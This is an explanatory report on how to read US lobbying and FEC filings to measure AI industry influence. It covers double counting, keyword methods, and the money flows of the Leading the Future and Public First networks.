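# Tracking AI industry lobbying and super PAC money through United States federal filings

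## What lobbying and election filings record

Anyone can spend money on United States federal politics by paying people to contact officials, which is lobbying, or by paying to help candidates win or lose. Separate federal laws require public filings for each. Lobbyists report to the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House of Representatives, and their filings show who received money to contact government. Political committees report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law, and their filings show who paid to influence elections.

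Artificial intelligence companies and their investors spend money on both lobbying and elections. OpenAI reported spending $890,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2025 in its *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026). Leading the Future is a political committee that began work in August 2025 and is partly funded by investors in the industry. It held $51.1 million in cash at the end of March 2026, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). Journalists, watchdog groups and AI governance researchers use figures like these to trace the industry's influence. The reliability of their findings depends a good deal on what the forms require and what they leave out.

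### Who has to register as a lobbyist

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 covers only some of the people who talk to Congress for a living. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a client's lobbyist as someone who is paid, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying activities over any three-month period. A lobbying contact is a spoken, written or electronic communication with a "covered official" about policy on the client's behalf. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president, White House staff and senior political appointees, but not most career civil servants. Lobbying activities include these contacts and the research and planning behind them.

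The 20 percent is a share of the time a person spends working for that one client, not of their whole working week. A consultant who gives a client ten hours a month and lobbies for two of them meets the test, but a lawyer who works for the client full time and lobbies for seven hours a week does not. The guidance also describes a law firm with two lawyers on one account. The first makes lobbying contacts but spends 15 percent of her time on lobbying, while the second spends 25 percent but makes no contacts. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register for that client, however much it earns from the work.

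A lobbying firm does not have to register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less a quarter for lobbying, and an organisation with its own lobbyists does not have to register if its total lobbying expenses are $16,000 or less a quarter. These thresholds took effect in January 2025 and will next change in January 2029, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Notices and Announcements*.

Anyone who crosses the registration thresholds has 45 days to file an LD-1, the registration form. They then file an LD-2 report every quarter, due 20 days after the quarter ends. Twice a year, the registrant and each of its lobbyists also file an LD-203, which lists gifts of $200 or more to federal candidates, party committees and leadership PACs (funds that politicians use to support their colleagues), along with payments for things such as events in an official's honour. The LD-203 does not cover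 their gifts to super PACs, which normally appear only in the FEC's records.

### An LD-2 report, field by field

A lobbying firm files a separate LD-2 for each client. An organisation with its own lobbyists files one for itself and is then both "registrant" and "client". The first page of Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) shows the standard layout. It starts with addresses and identification numbers, followed by the year and quarter, then boxes to mark an amendment, the end of a registration, or a quarter without lobbying. An amended report replaces an earlier one, but an unfiltered download will include both, so the amendment box helps anyone counting filings avoid double counting. Line 12 then gives a firm's income or line 13 an organisation's expenses, and line 14 is for the accounting method.

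The rest of the form has one block for each general issue code the filer reports. The filer picks each code from a fixed list, which has none for AI, and describes the specific issues in free text. Each block also lists the houses of Congress and agencies contacted, the lobbyists active on that issue, and any interest a foreign entity has in it. When a lobbyist first appears for a client, the filer must add any covered government post the lobbyist held in the previous 20 years. The form has no field for whether the client supports or opposes a bill.

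In one filing from outside the AI industry, the American Association for Justice (2026), the trade group of trial lawyers, reported $1.48 million in expenses for the first quarter of 2026. Under the code for science and technology, it listed lobbying on AI and legal liability, along with dozens of items on privacy and children's online safety. Under government issues, it included the proposed moratorium on state AI laws in a long list that also covered courts and veterans' benefits. The report doesn't divide the total by issue, so readers can't tell how much was spent on AI.

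Some filers reveal more than others in the free text. Under the guidance, a bill number alone is inadequate, since many bills are long and a client may care about only one clause. But the guidance does not have the force of law, and the Act is enforced by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, not by the House and Senate offices that issue the guidance.

### Income, expenses and the same dollar twice

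A lobbying firm reports what each client paid it for lobbying, including costs it passed on. An organisation with its own lobbyists reports everything it spent on lobbying, including staff pay, overheads, outside firms' fees and the share of its trade association dues that went to lobbying. If a chief executive who is not a lobbyist flies to Washington for one meeting with a covered official, the total should include the ticket and the executive's salary for those hours. Firms and organisations both give good-faith estimates, rounded to the nearest $10,000, or tick a box for amounts under $5,000.

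Organisations also choose among three accounting methods.

| Method | Definition of lobbying | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Lobbying Disclosure Act's own | Any organisation with its own lobbyists |
| B | Tax code, section 6033(b)(8) | Charities that report lobbying to the tax authority |
| C | Tax code, section 162(e) | Businesses and trade associations subject to that section |

The choice of method changes what the total includes. Method A leaves out state lobbying and "grassroots" lobbying, such as advertisements that urge citizens to call their representatives. The tax definitions include both, and filers may not subtract them, but those definitions cover fewer executive branch officials. An AI company on Method A could therefore run a large advertising campaign about a bill, and its reported lobbying expenses would hardly change. Totals reported under different methods are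 not strictly comparable. Filers on a tax method must keep it for a whole calendar year, so a jump in January may reflect a change of method, which line 14 would show, rather than a political cause.

The most common mistake is to add a company's lobbying expenses to the income of the firms it hired, which counts the firms' fees twice. In one example from the U.S. House of Representatives, a trade association spends $10,000 on its employees' lobbying and pays $7,000 to an outside firm. The association's expenses are $17,000, including the fee, and the firm separately reports its $7,000 as income. Adding the two gives $24,000 for $17,000 of lobbying. After rounding, the reports would show $20,000 and $10,000, for a total of $30,000. Subcontracting can cause more double counting, because a firm that hires a second firm for the same client reports its gross income, including the share that the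 second firm also reports.

To avoid counting the same money twice, researchers usually use the organisation's own spending figure where it files one, and add up the outside firms' reported income only where it does not. To count every lobbyist working for a company, however, they need the outside firms' reports as well, because the company's LD-2 names only its own employees. Coalition lobbying is even harder to trace to individual companies, because the form lists the coalition as the client. A member company has to be disclosed only if it contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter and takes an active part in directing the lobbying.

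### Election money and its timetable

Super PACs, which date from court rulings in 2010, are the most important type of election committee for AI money. They may raise unlimited sums from people, companies and unions, provided they give nothing to candidates and do not coordinate their spending with them. An ordinary company PAC operates on a much smaller scale. Anthropic set one up in April 2026. It can give directly to candidates but is funded by voluntary employee contributions, capped at $5,000 per person a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

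A super PAC's typical purchase is an independent expenditure, which is a communication, usually an advertisement, that expressly calls for a candidate's election or defeat and is made without coordinating with a candidate or party. These purchases lead to two kinds of report with different filing schedules.

Regular reports cover all receipts and payments, with donors' names. In an election year, a committee files them monthly or quarterly (on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 31 January), with extra reports around elections. It must report independent expenditures much sooner. Until the 20th day before an election, a committee that spends $10,000 or more on a race must report within 48 hours of the advertisement's appearance. After that day, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. These reports list the candidate, the amount, whether the spending was for or against the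 candidate, and the company paid, sometimes an obscure vendor, but they do not show who funded the committee.

The public can find an advertisement's cost in an FEC filing two days after seeing it, but weeks before learning whose money paid for it. The last regular report before the election of 3 November 2026 covered the period through 14 October. A super PAC that received money on 15 October did not have to disclose it until the post-election report, due on 3 December.

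Disclosure also lags in quieter months. Leading the Future received $25 million from A16Z Capital Management, an entity of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, on 11 February 2026, but the gift did not appear in a filing until the quarterly report of 15 April, nine weeks later. Below the $25 million entry, that report lists two more of $12.5 million, one for each of the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz. These attribute the same gift to the partners behind it, so adding all three entries gives a mistaken total of $50 million. The committee reported no independent expenditures of its own that quarter, but it gave $10 million to other committees, whose filings a reader has to open separately.

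Sometimes the donor listed on the form is a nonprofit, and federal filings usually don't show who funded it. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit, named after its section of the tax code, is an advocacy organisation that may take part in politics as long as politics is not its primary purpose. It generally doesn't have to name its donors publicly. If it gives to a super PAC, the super PAC lists only the nonprofit. If it makes independent expenditures itself, it must report them to the FEC, but it names only donors who gave for the purpose of influencing elections, and most donors can avoid giving on those terms. Its annual tax return shows its total revenue and its grants to other groups. The 2026 return is due in May 2027, or in November with an extension.

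### Where to find the data

Federal lobbying filings moved to a new website, lda.gov, in 2026. For years, researchers had used the Senate's site, lda.senate.gov, or a separate search run by the House Clerk. State and Federal Communications' *New U.S. Federal Website Launches for LDA Report Searches* (2026) announced that lda.gov would combine the two searches after 31 July. The U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) Reports* page had earlier given 30 June as the closing date for lda.senate.gov, but the Senate's *Request a password reset* page later gave 31 July. Links in older studies may therefore fail, and scripts written for the old address need updating. The House Clerk's lobbying site still provides guidance and deadlines.

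Anyone can search lda.gov by hand or download filings in bulk through its API, an interface for programs. The U.S. Senate's *Terms of Service for Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) Document Downloads* allow 15 requests a minute without a key and 120 with one. Users should cite the date of access, since filers can amend a report long after the deadline. The FEC also offers free search pages, bulk files and an API.

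In the raw filings, one company may appear under several spellings or under its subsidiaries' names, and neither filing system assigns donors to industries. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit research group in Washington, standardises names, links subsidiaries to parents and gives each donor or client an industry code. But its categories predate the AI boom, and a venture capital firm's gift counts as finance even if the firm hopes to gain from AI policy. OpenSecrets closed its public API in April 2025, so researchers who want its coding at scale have to use its download files or arrange access with the group.

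### How accurate the lobbying reports are

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, checks a sample of lobbying filings every year. GAO auditors drew 101 LD-2 reports at random for *2025 Lobbying Disclosure*, published on 30 June 2026, from 71,497 filed for the year to June 2025, leaving out those with no activity or less than $5,000. They interviewed the filers and asked for documents. They also compared 160 LD-203 reports with the FEC's database.

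| What GAO checked | Estimated share of reports |
|---|---|
| LD-2: documents confirmed income or expenses | 94% |
| LD-2: documents confirmed all issue codes | 87% |
| LD-2: documents confirmed all listed lobbyists | 80% |
| LD-2: may have failed to disclose former government posts properly | about 22% |
| LD-203: omitted at least one reportable contribution | 7% |

The margins of error are wide, up to 10 percentage points for the first three rows, 9 for the fourth and 5 for the last. A missing document is weak evidence of a false report, because the law does not require lobbyists to keep records. Even so, the money totals look sound as totals, while the reporting of former government posts looks unreliable. A study of how many AI lobbyists once worked in government will probably undercount them if it relies on that field alone. GAO lists the issue codes among the elements it confirmed with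 filers, but not the free-text descriptions, where AI appears.

The larger limit is that every report in the sample came from someone who had registered. The law does not require GAO to look for people who should have registered and did not, or to judge whether filers reported all their lobbying, and the audit does neither. Enforcement also misses people who never registered, because it starts when the Senate and House offices notice that a known registrant has missed a report. After a warning, they refer the case to the U.S. Attorney's Office, which had received 12,391 such referrals for the filing years 2016 to 2025. By December 2025, about 46 percent of them had ended with the missing report filed. Officials reported no civil or criminal action against any lobbyist in 2025.

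Many people who work on policy are also legally absent from the register. For example, an AI company's policy adviser who spends 15 percent of their time on lobbying is not named on any form. If the company has registered, the single total it reports for expenses should include the cost of those hours.

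## How AI lobbying is counted

The LD-2 report has no code for AI and doesn't break down money by subject, so researchers have to produce their own figures for AI lobbying. They first decide which reports concern AI, usually by searching the free text for a list of words. Then they choose whether to count clients, lobbyists, lobbyist-client pairs or dollars. Published totals differ widely, mostly because of these choices.

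### One report counted several ways

The American Association for Justice's report for the first quarter of 2026 is a good test case because AI is a small part of it. The trial lawyers' group named 12 lobbyists and used 15 general issue codes, on matters from asbestos to railway safety. "Artificial intelligence" appears only under the science and technology code, where the association listed ten of the 12 lobbyists. The abbreviation "AI" also appears under the government issues code, with 11 lobbyists, in a mention of the AI moratorium in the 2025 budget bill. Congress dropped the moratorium before passing the bill in July 2025, so the association had probably carried the line over from earlier reports. A search that includes autonomous vehicles would also match the automotive code, with nine lobbyists.

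The association adds one to a count of clients. It adds 10 to a count of lobbyists if the search is for "artificial intelligence" alone, and 12 if the search includes "AI", because the two matching codes together cover the whole team. It adds the same number to a count of lobbyist-client pairs. Each lobbyist counts equally, whether they spent one afternoon on an AI bill or worked on nothing else.

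The range is far wider for money.

| Rule for the association's $1.48 million | Amount counted as AI lobbying |
|---|---|
| Count the whole report | $1,480,000 |
| Split equally among 15 codes, count the three that match | $296,000 |
| Split equally among 15 codes, count science and technology only | about $98,700 |
| Split the science and technology share equally among its items | about $7,000 |
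| Count only the income of outside lobbying firms | $0 |

An equal split has no basis in what the association spent on each issue, though it looks more careful than counting the whole report. It assigns the same amount to aviation, where the entire description is "General lobbying on aviation safety", as to science and technology, where the association listed about 40 items, three of which name AI. It also assigns more money to a subject when the filer spreads it over several codes. Some websites apply the split automatically. For example, Congress.wiki's *Anthropic, PBC*, a profile of the company's lobbying, ranks issues by dividing each filing's amount evenly among them.

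A search for "AI" has to match it as a separate word, because the same letters appear in the names of the FAIR Act, the REPAIR Act and the CLAIM Act, all of which the association's report mentions. The report also lists draft legislation on chatbots and a bill on deepfakes, which the search would miss if the filer had not used "AI" elsewhere.

### Public Citizen's count of lobbyists

The most widely quoted count comes from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate AI. For the group's report, *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched House lobbying data from 2020 to 2025 for artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles and systems, and data centres. They also searched for variants such as "A.I." and a few related terms, including "large language model" and "facial recognition".

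| Year | Lobbyists | Share of all federal lobbyists | Clients | Lobbyist-client pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% | 315 | 1,669 |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% | 283 | 1,617 |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% | 304 | 1,672 |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% | 594 | 3,555 |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% | 821 | 4,792 |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% | 1,024 | 6,110 |

From 2022 to 2025, the number of AI lobbyists rose by 168 percent, clients by 237 percent and lobbyist-client pairs by 265 percent. Tanglis and O'Grady prefer pairs as a measure of activity, because a count of people does not change when a lobbyist goes from five AI clients to ten. Dividing pairs by clients gives an average of 5.5 AI lobbyists per client in 2022 and 6.0 in 2025, so nearly all of the increase in pairs came from more organisations mentioning AI.

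The share of all lobbyists is Public Citizen's count of AI lobbyists divided by OpenSecrets' total of 13,699 federal lobbyists for 2025. The two groups may differ in how they count a lobbyist whose name is spelled two ways. Even if the AI count were 10 percent too high or too low, the share would still be between 23 and 29 percent.

The meaning of the share is less certain because it includes everyone who reported AI lobbying at least once in the year, however little they did. *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*, the title of Public Citizen's press release for the study, is therefore stronger than the finding. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of AI lobbyists grew by 2,238, while the whole profession grew by only 1,036. Even if all 1,036 additional lobbyists had worked on AI, they would account for less than half of the rise in AI lobbyists. The rest must come from lobbyists whose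 portfolios would not have included AI earlier.

Some of the report's other percentages don't measure what their wording suggests. The report says that 5,016 "lobbyists", or 82 percent, work for corporations and corporate trade groups, but this is a share of the 6,110 lobbyist-client pairs, not of the 3,570 people. It also says that software and services companies have 1,448 lobbyists, "30% of total AI lobbyists", but 1,448 is 41 percent of the people or 24 percent of the pairs. The 30 percent implies a total of about 4,800, which is probably the number of pairs in which the client is an individual company.

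The number of lobbyists who mentioned data centres rose from 68 in 2022 to 406 in 2025, an increase of 497 percent, which Tanglis and O'Grady's report rounds to "nearly 500". The web version of the report gives 449 percent for the same period, but that is the growth from 2023, when there were 74. Public Citizen did not search for data centres in its previous AI lobbying report, published in 2024, so comparing that report's totals with the 2025 total overstates the growth in AI lobbying. The recalculated figures in the table avoid this problem. Including data centres has a limited effect on the 2025 total, because 90 percent of that year's lobbyists matched the search for AI itself.

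### Changes in wording and changes in lobbying

A keyword search partly measures how often filers write "AI", and the term became far more common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A lobbyist who described the same client work as "automated decision-making" in 2021 and as "AI" in 2024 would look like a new AI lobbyist. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* that anyone with a past in tech lobbying has "probably rebranded" as an AI lobbyist.

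OpenSecrets' counts suggest that the choice of search terms greatly affects the results. The group searched for "AI" and "artificial intelligence", according to the newsletter article *AI Lobby Expands*. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reports that OpenSecrets found 460 organisations lobbying on AI in 2023, up more than 190 percent in a year, which implies fewer than 160 in 2022. Public Citizen used a longer list of terms and found 304 clients in 2022 and 594 in 2023, an increase of 95 percent. The narrower search found fewer organisations but twice the growth. This would make sense if many clients in 2022 were already lobbying on related technology under other names, such as autonomous vehicles, but the two groups may also have combined parent companies and subsidiaries differently.

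ABC News also gives an OpenSecrets count of 462 for 2024. This must be a partial count, although it looks like a plateau, because *AI Lobby Expands* reports a rise of more than 20 percent in the first half of that year alone.

But new wording can't explain all of the growth. More than 100 organisations hired lobbyists for the first time in the first quarter of 2026 as disputes over AI grew, according to *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026). These first-time clients had no earlier reports with descriptions to relabel. Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, also said in Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) that in industries such as finance and health care, "everyone suddenly has to take a position on AI". His statement is weak evidence by itself because he sells this kind of lobbying.

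Tanglis and O'Grady note that a search can also undercount lobbying, because it misses activity that filers describe vaguely. They think some filers who wrote "energy infrastructure" were probably lobbying on data centres, but they left those reports out because the phrase covers so much else. Their count also misses work that lobbying reports don't cover, such as data centre companies' involvement in rule-making at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.

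Vague descriptions make the count for a given year too low, while relabelling exaggerates growth between years. Both errors can occur together, since vague wording in 2021 lowers the initial count and makes later growth look larger. It is therefore quite possible that more than 3,570 lobbyists dealt with AI in 2025 and that lobbying on AI still grew by less than 168 percent after 2022. To estimate how much the growth is overstated, a researcher could take the clients that first matched in 2023 and check their 2022 reports for the same bills and products under older names.

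### Counting the money

Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Its reporters searched filings from 2019 onwards for a long list of keywords, including "machine learning" and "chatbot" but also broader terms such as "big data", "internet of things" and "smart glasses". They added up the income that outside firms reported from clients and left out reports that organisations filed for themselves. When a report covered several subjects, they counted its full amount.

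The $130 million therefore includes fees for work that had nothing to do with AI, but it omits what companies spent on their own staff, which is most of the money at the largest ones. Microsoft paid outside firms a little over $772,000 for lobbying that touched on AI in the first quarter of 2026 and spent nearly $2.4 million on lobbying overall, according to Oprysko. Anthropic paid outside firms $490,000 and OpenAI paid them $330,000. For each of the three companies, these fees were about a third of its total lobbying spending. The figure also omits firms' fees for advice that doesn't require registration. The defence company TurbineOne, for example, uses Forbes Tate Partners for its AI messaging, but the firm is not registered to lobby for it.

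The $130 million also includes spending by organizations outside the AI industry. The Recording Industry Association of America, which is fighting AI companies over copyright, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million of it. Two months later, Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future* (2026) reported that "AI lobbying hit a record $130 million" without these qualifications.

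The series is more useful for measuring long-term growth. Bloomberg Government put lobbying firms' AI income at almost $420 million since 2019, including nearly $300 million since the start of 2023. That leaves about $30 million a year for 2019 to 2022, so the 2025 total was more than four times the earlier average. Because the keyword list includes older terms, relabelling should distort this comparison less than it would a search for "AI" alone. Relabelling can still change the dollar total substantially, because adding one keyword to a report causes its full value to be counted.

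The next published figure does not fit the series. Oprysko, also drawing on a Bloomberg Government analysis, reported more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier. This implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the $37.2 million that firms earned in the fourth quarter of 2025, reported as a record. The two published figures must therefore be based on different keywords, filings or rules. Comparing them would give a 42 percent rise in three months, at least part of which would come from the change of method. The 36 percent is safer to quote, provided the analysts treated both first quarters alike.

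Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, adds up everything a chosen list of companies spent on lobbying, rather than searching filings for keywords. Its *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) covers 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their main trade associations. Together they spent $41.8 million in the first half of 2026, about 10 percent more than the same organisations spent a year earlier. Because the method doesn't rely on keywords, changes in the wording of filings can't explain the rise. However, the total includes lobbying on subjects other than AI and leaves out the hundreds of organisations outside technology that also lobby on AI.

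Issue One's figure also shows that early totals can change. The group raised it by $740,000 on 21 July, the day after the filing deadline, when a report from TikTok's American joint venture appeared on the Senate's website. A subheading on the same page wrongly gives $41.8 million as the total for April to June. That amount matches the daily average of $230,000 only if it covers six months, and Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) had already put the total for January to March at $20 million.

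The list of companies also changes between reports. Minkin (2025), writing for Issue One, found $50 million in spending for the first nine months of 2025, but for only seven companies. Comparisons within a single Issue One report are better for measuring a trend because they cover the same companies in both periods.

### Totals for Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI

Finding a single company's total doesn't require a keyword search, because the company's own LD-2 gives one figure that should already include outside firms' fees. For 2026, the first-quarter totals below come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and the second-quarter totals from Issue One. Meta's third-quarter total comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

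| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | nearly $6 million | $5.9 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million | part of a combined figure, below |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million | part of a combined figure, below |

Meta's spending was close to the $5.8 million it had reported for the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Spending by the two AI companies grew much faster, from a lower base. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's spending nearly tripled to $3.53 million and OpenAI's nearly doubled to $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian news item citing the *Financial Times*. Meta also lobbies on content moderation, digital taxes, privacy and online safety, so the table does not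 show that it spends more than Anthropic on AI policy.

Even totals for a single company vary depending on which filings researchers include. Digi.no puts Google's lobbying spending at about $6.5 million for the first half of 2026, while Issue One puts that of its parent company, Alphabet, at $5.3 million for the second quarter alone. The two sources probably count subsidiaries or outside firms differently. Congress.wiki lists only $240,000 for "Anthropic, PBC" across four filings, less than a sixth of what Anthropic reported for the first quarter of 2026.

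*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), put the combined third-quarter lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million. It reported a 23 percent rise from the second quarter, which implies second-quarter spending of about $6.1 million. But Issue One's second-quarter figures for the same companies total only $4.42 million, about $1.7 million less. The gap may exist because POGO counted outside firms' fees twice. Anthropic and OpenAI alone paid outside firms $820,000 in the first quarter, about half the gap. If the 23 percent growth rate is right and Issue One's figures are the better base, the three companies spent about $5.4 million in the third quarter.

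## Following money through the Leading the Future network

A company's LD-2 report gives one total for all its federal lobbying, but election money has no such total because a donor often gives to one committee, which passes the money to others that buy the advertisements. Leading the Future, which registered as a super PAC on 15 August 2025, sends most of its money to two affiliated super PACs, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. A fourth super PAC, Building the Future, promotes candidates who favour data centres and began advertising only in mid-October 2026. The network also includes Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that campaigns on AI issues without naming its donors.

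The figures below come mainly from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in technology writer Molly White's spending tracker, as it stood in early December 2026. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) drew its figures for the two $20 million transfers from FEC filings a month earlier.

| Organisation | Money from outside the network | Money from Leading the Future | Independent expenditures |
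|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $75.1 million | – | none listed |
| Think Big | $500,000 | $20 million | $18.7 million |
| American Mission | $250,000 | $20 million | $16.3 million |
| Building the Future | none listed | none listed | $2.5 million |
| Build American AI | undisclosed | at least $500,000 | none listed |

Building the Future seems to have spent $2.5 million without raising anything, probably because donors appear in the filings later than advertisements do.

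### Who gave the money

Four gifts make up almost all of the network's outside money.

| Date | Contributor named on the form | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | A16Z Capital Management, LLC | $25 million |
| 12 September 2025 | Greg Brockman | $12.5 million |
| 12 September 2025 | Anna Brockman | $12.5 million |
| 11 February 2026 | A16Z Capital Management, LLC | $25 million |

The AI search company Perplexity added $100,000 in August 2025.

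Both Andreessen Horowitz gifts came from the firm and total $50 million. The $12.5 million entries for Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz under each gift divide the firm's money equally between its founders and do not add to the total. The news outlet NOTUS (2026) reported that each man "personally gave" $12.5 million in 2025, but the filing names the firm as the contributor.

OpenAI's name appears beside the gift from Greg Brockman, its president, only because the form has a field for the donor's employer. Leading the Future's year-end and first-quarter reports do not list OpenAI as a contributor. The year-end report gives no employer for Brockman's wife, Anna.

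Some trackers nevertheless count gifts like these as company money. According to White's *About*, her site credits a company with a contribution if the company made it or if the donor lists the company as an employer. The site's page on the network credits $25 million to an unnamed "AI company", which matches the two Brockman gifts. A chart in White's *I’m launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics* lists contributions of $37.6 million from OpenAI and $20 million from Anthropic. Anthropic's $20 million appears to have come from the company itself, but OpenAI's figure includes money that its president gave in his own name.

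White names Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, as one of the people behind the Leading the Future network. A researcher can report that connection without calling OpenAI a donor.

### Removing transfers between committees

By the end of 2025, Leading the Future had reported receipts of $50.3 million and Think Big $5.5 million. Think Big's total includes $5 million that it received from Leading the Future on 15 December. Excluding that transfer, the two committees' combined receipts were $50.8 million rather than $55.8 million.

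American Mission's total needs the same correction, because $5 million of it came from Leading the Future. The committee also received $250,000 from Lonsdale Enterprises, a company linked to Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. The three committees' receipts add up to $61.1 million, of which $51.1 million was new money. About $210,000 of that was bank interest, leaving just under $50.9 million in donations. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) gave the network's total as $50.8 million, probably because it left out either the Lonsdale Enterprises gift or the interest.

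Counting transfers between the committees as new donations inflates the total further as the committees move more money. By November 2026, Leading the Future had sent $20 million to each of its two affiliates. Adding the three committees' donations and transfers would give about $116 million, but outside donors had given only $75.9 million. Even Citation Needed seems to have failed to exclude one transfer. Its combined total of $80.8 million is about $5 million more than the sum of the donations on the same page, and Think Big received a transfer of exactly $5 million in December 2025.

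Spending totals can count the same money twice. *Leading the Future*, a tracker page from the AI politics publication Transformer, lists $24.39 million as the committee's "total spent" up to March 2026, but no independent expenditures. Of that money, $20 million had gone to Think Big and American Mission, which would report it again when they bought advertisements. Adding up independent expenditures is a safer way to measure election spending across the network.

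Ambiguous wording in news reports can also lead to large errors. NOTUS wrote that Leading the Future gave $5 million each to "two affiliated super PACs" and Build American AI, which reads as if Build American AI, a nonprofit, also received $5 million. The filing shows a $500,000 donation to the nonprofit on 9 October 2025.

### Announced totals and filed receipts

In January 2026, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, more than twice what the three super PACs had reported. The announced total included money raised by nonprofits, which don't report to the FEC.

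The $125 million that the network said it had raised probably included pledges. The network also announced that it had $70 million in cash at the end of the year. If it had received the full $125 million, it must have spent $55 million by then. The super PACs' filings account for only about $1.5 million of that, so Build American AI and other affiliates would have had to spend more than $50 million in a few months.

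The next announcement also suggests that the network counts money before receiving it. In April, the network put its total at more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. That was about $15 million more than in January, although Andreessen Horowitz had given $25 million in the meantime. The January total had probably already included at least part of the firm's gift. The three super PACs' filings showed $76.3 million in new money by the end of March.

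Reports on the launch differed on whether the network had already received the money. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wrote that the network "anticipates raising $100 million", while Minkin wrote that investors had "invested an initial $100 million".

The $125 million figure can also come from double counting. Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026) to the FEC lists $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz, another $25 million from each of the firm's two founders, $25 million from the Brockmans and $100,000 from Perplexity. These add up to $125.1 million, but the founders' $50 million is the firm's money counted again, so the correct sum is $75.1 million. Koltai also gives $125 million for the same main donors and cites FEC filings. Because the mistaken sum matches the figure announced in January, each can appear to confirm the other.

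### Public First and Anthropic's gifts

The rival Public First network, which favours stricter AI rules, is centred on a nonprofit instead of a super PAC. The nonprofit, a 501(c)(4) called Public First Action, funds Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democratic races, Defending Our Values PAC for Republican races, and the bipartisan Public First PAC.

Koltai found that by early November 2026 Public First Action had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First PAC, a total of $24.3 million. Public First PAC also raises money from individuals. It took in about $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million. Public First PAC passed about $4.3 million to the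 other two super PACs over the election cycle, so the sum of the three committees' receipts counts that money twice unless it is subtracted.

Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million. When Anthropic (2026) announced the first $20 million on 12 February, it said the money was for public education about AI and support for safeguards, and did not mention a ban on election spending. On 21 July, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million and stated that Public First Action could not use either gift to "influence the election of any candidate for federal, state, or local office". The restriction may predate that announcement, because a forum post, *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, mentions only the first $20 million and already describes it as legally restricted to education and public awareness.

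If Public First Action has kept to the restriction, none of the $24.3 million it gave its super PACs came from Anthropic's gifts. The nonprofit announced on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, and Anthropic had given $20 million of that by then, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). So more than $60 million must have come from other donors, which is enough to cover what the super PACs received. The public can't identify most of those donors.

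No public filing shows whether the nonprofit kept the money separate. Anthropic's gifts could also have helped the super PACs indirectly, by covering education work that Public First Action would otherwise have paid for with unrestricted donations. Still, describing the super PACs' spending as Anthropic's is inaccurate. The records show gifts to the super PACs from the company's executives and staff, and Anthropic's announcements show corporate gifts to the nonprofit for other purposes.

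### Money that goes to state races

An FEC search misses much of the money that AI companies spend on state elections, because committees in those races often report to state agencies. Meta, for example, has pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to two committees that focus on state politics, Meta California and American Technology Excellence Project, according to Minkin. *AI PAC Independent Expenditures*, an online tracker that combines federal and state filings, recorded $1.6 million in spending by Meta's network up to 6 March 2026, about a tenth of the $15.9 million it recorded for the Meta, Leading the Future and Public First networks together.

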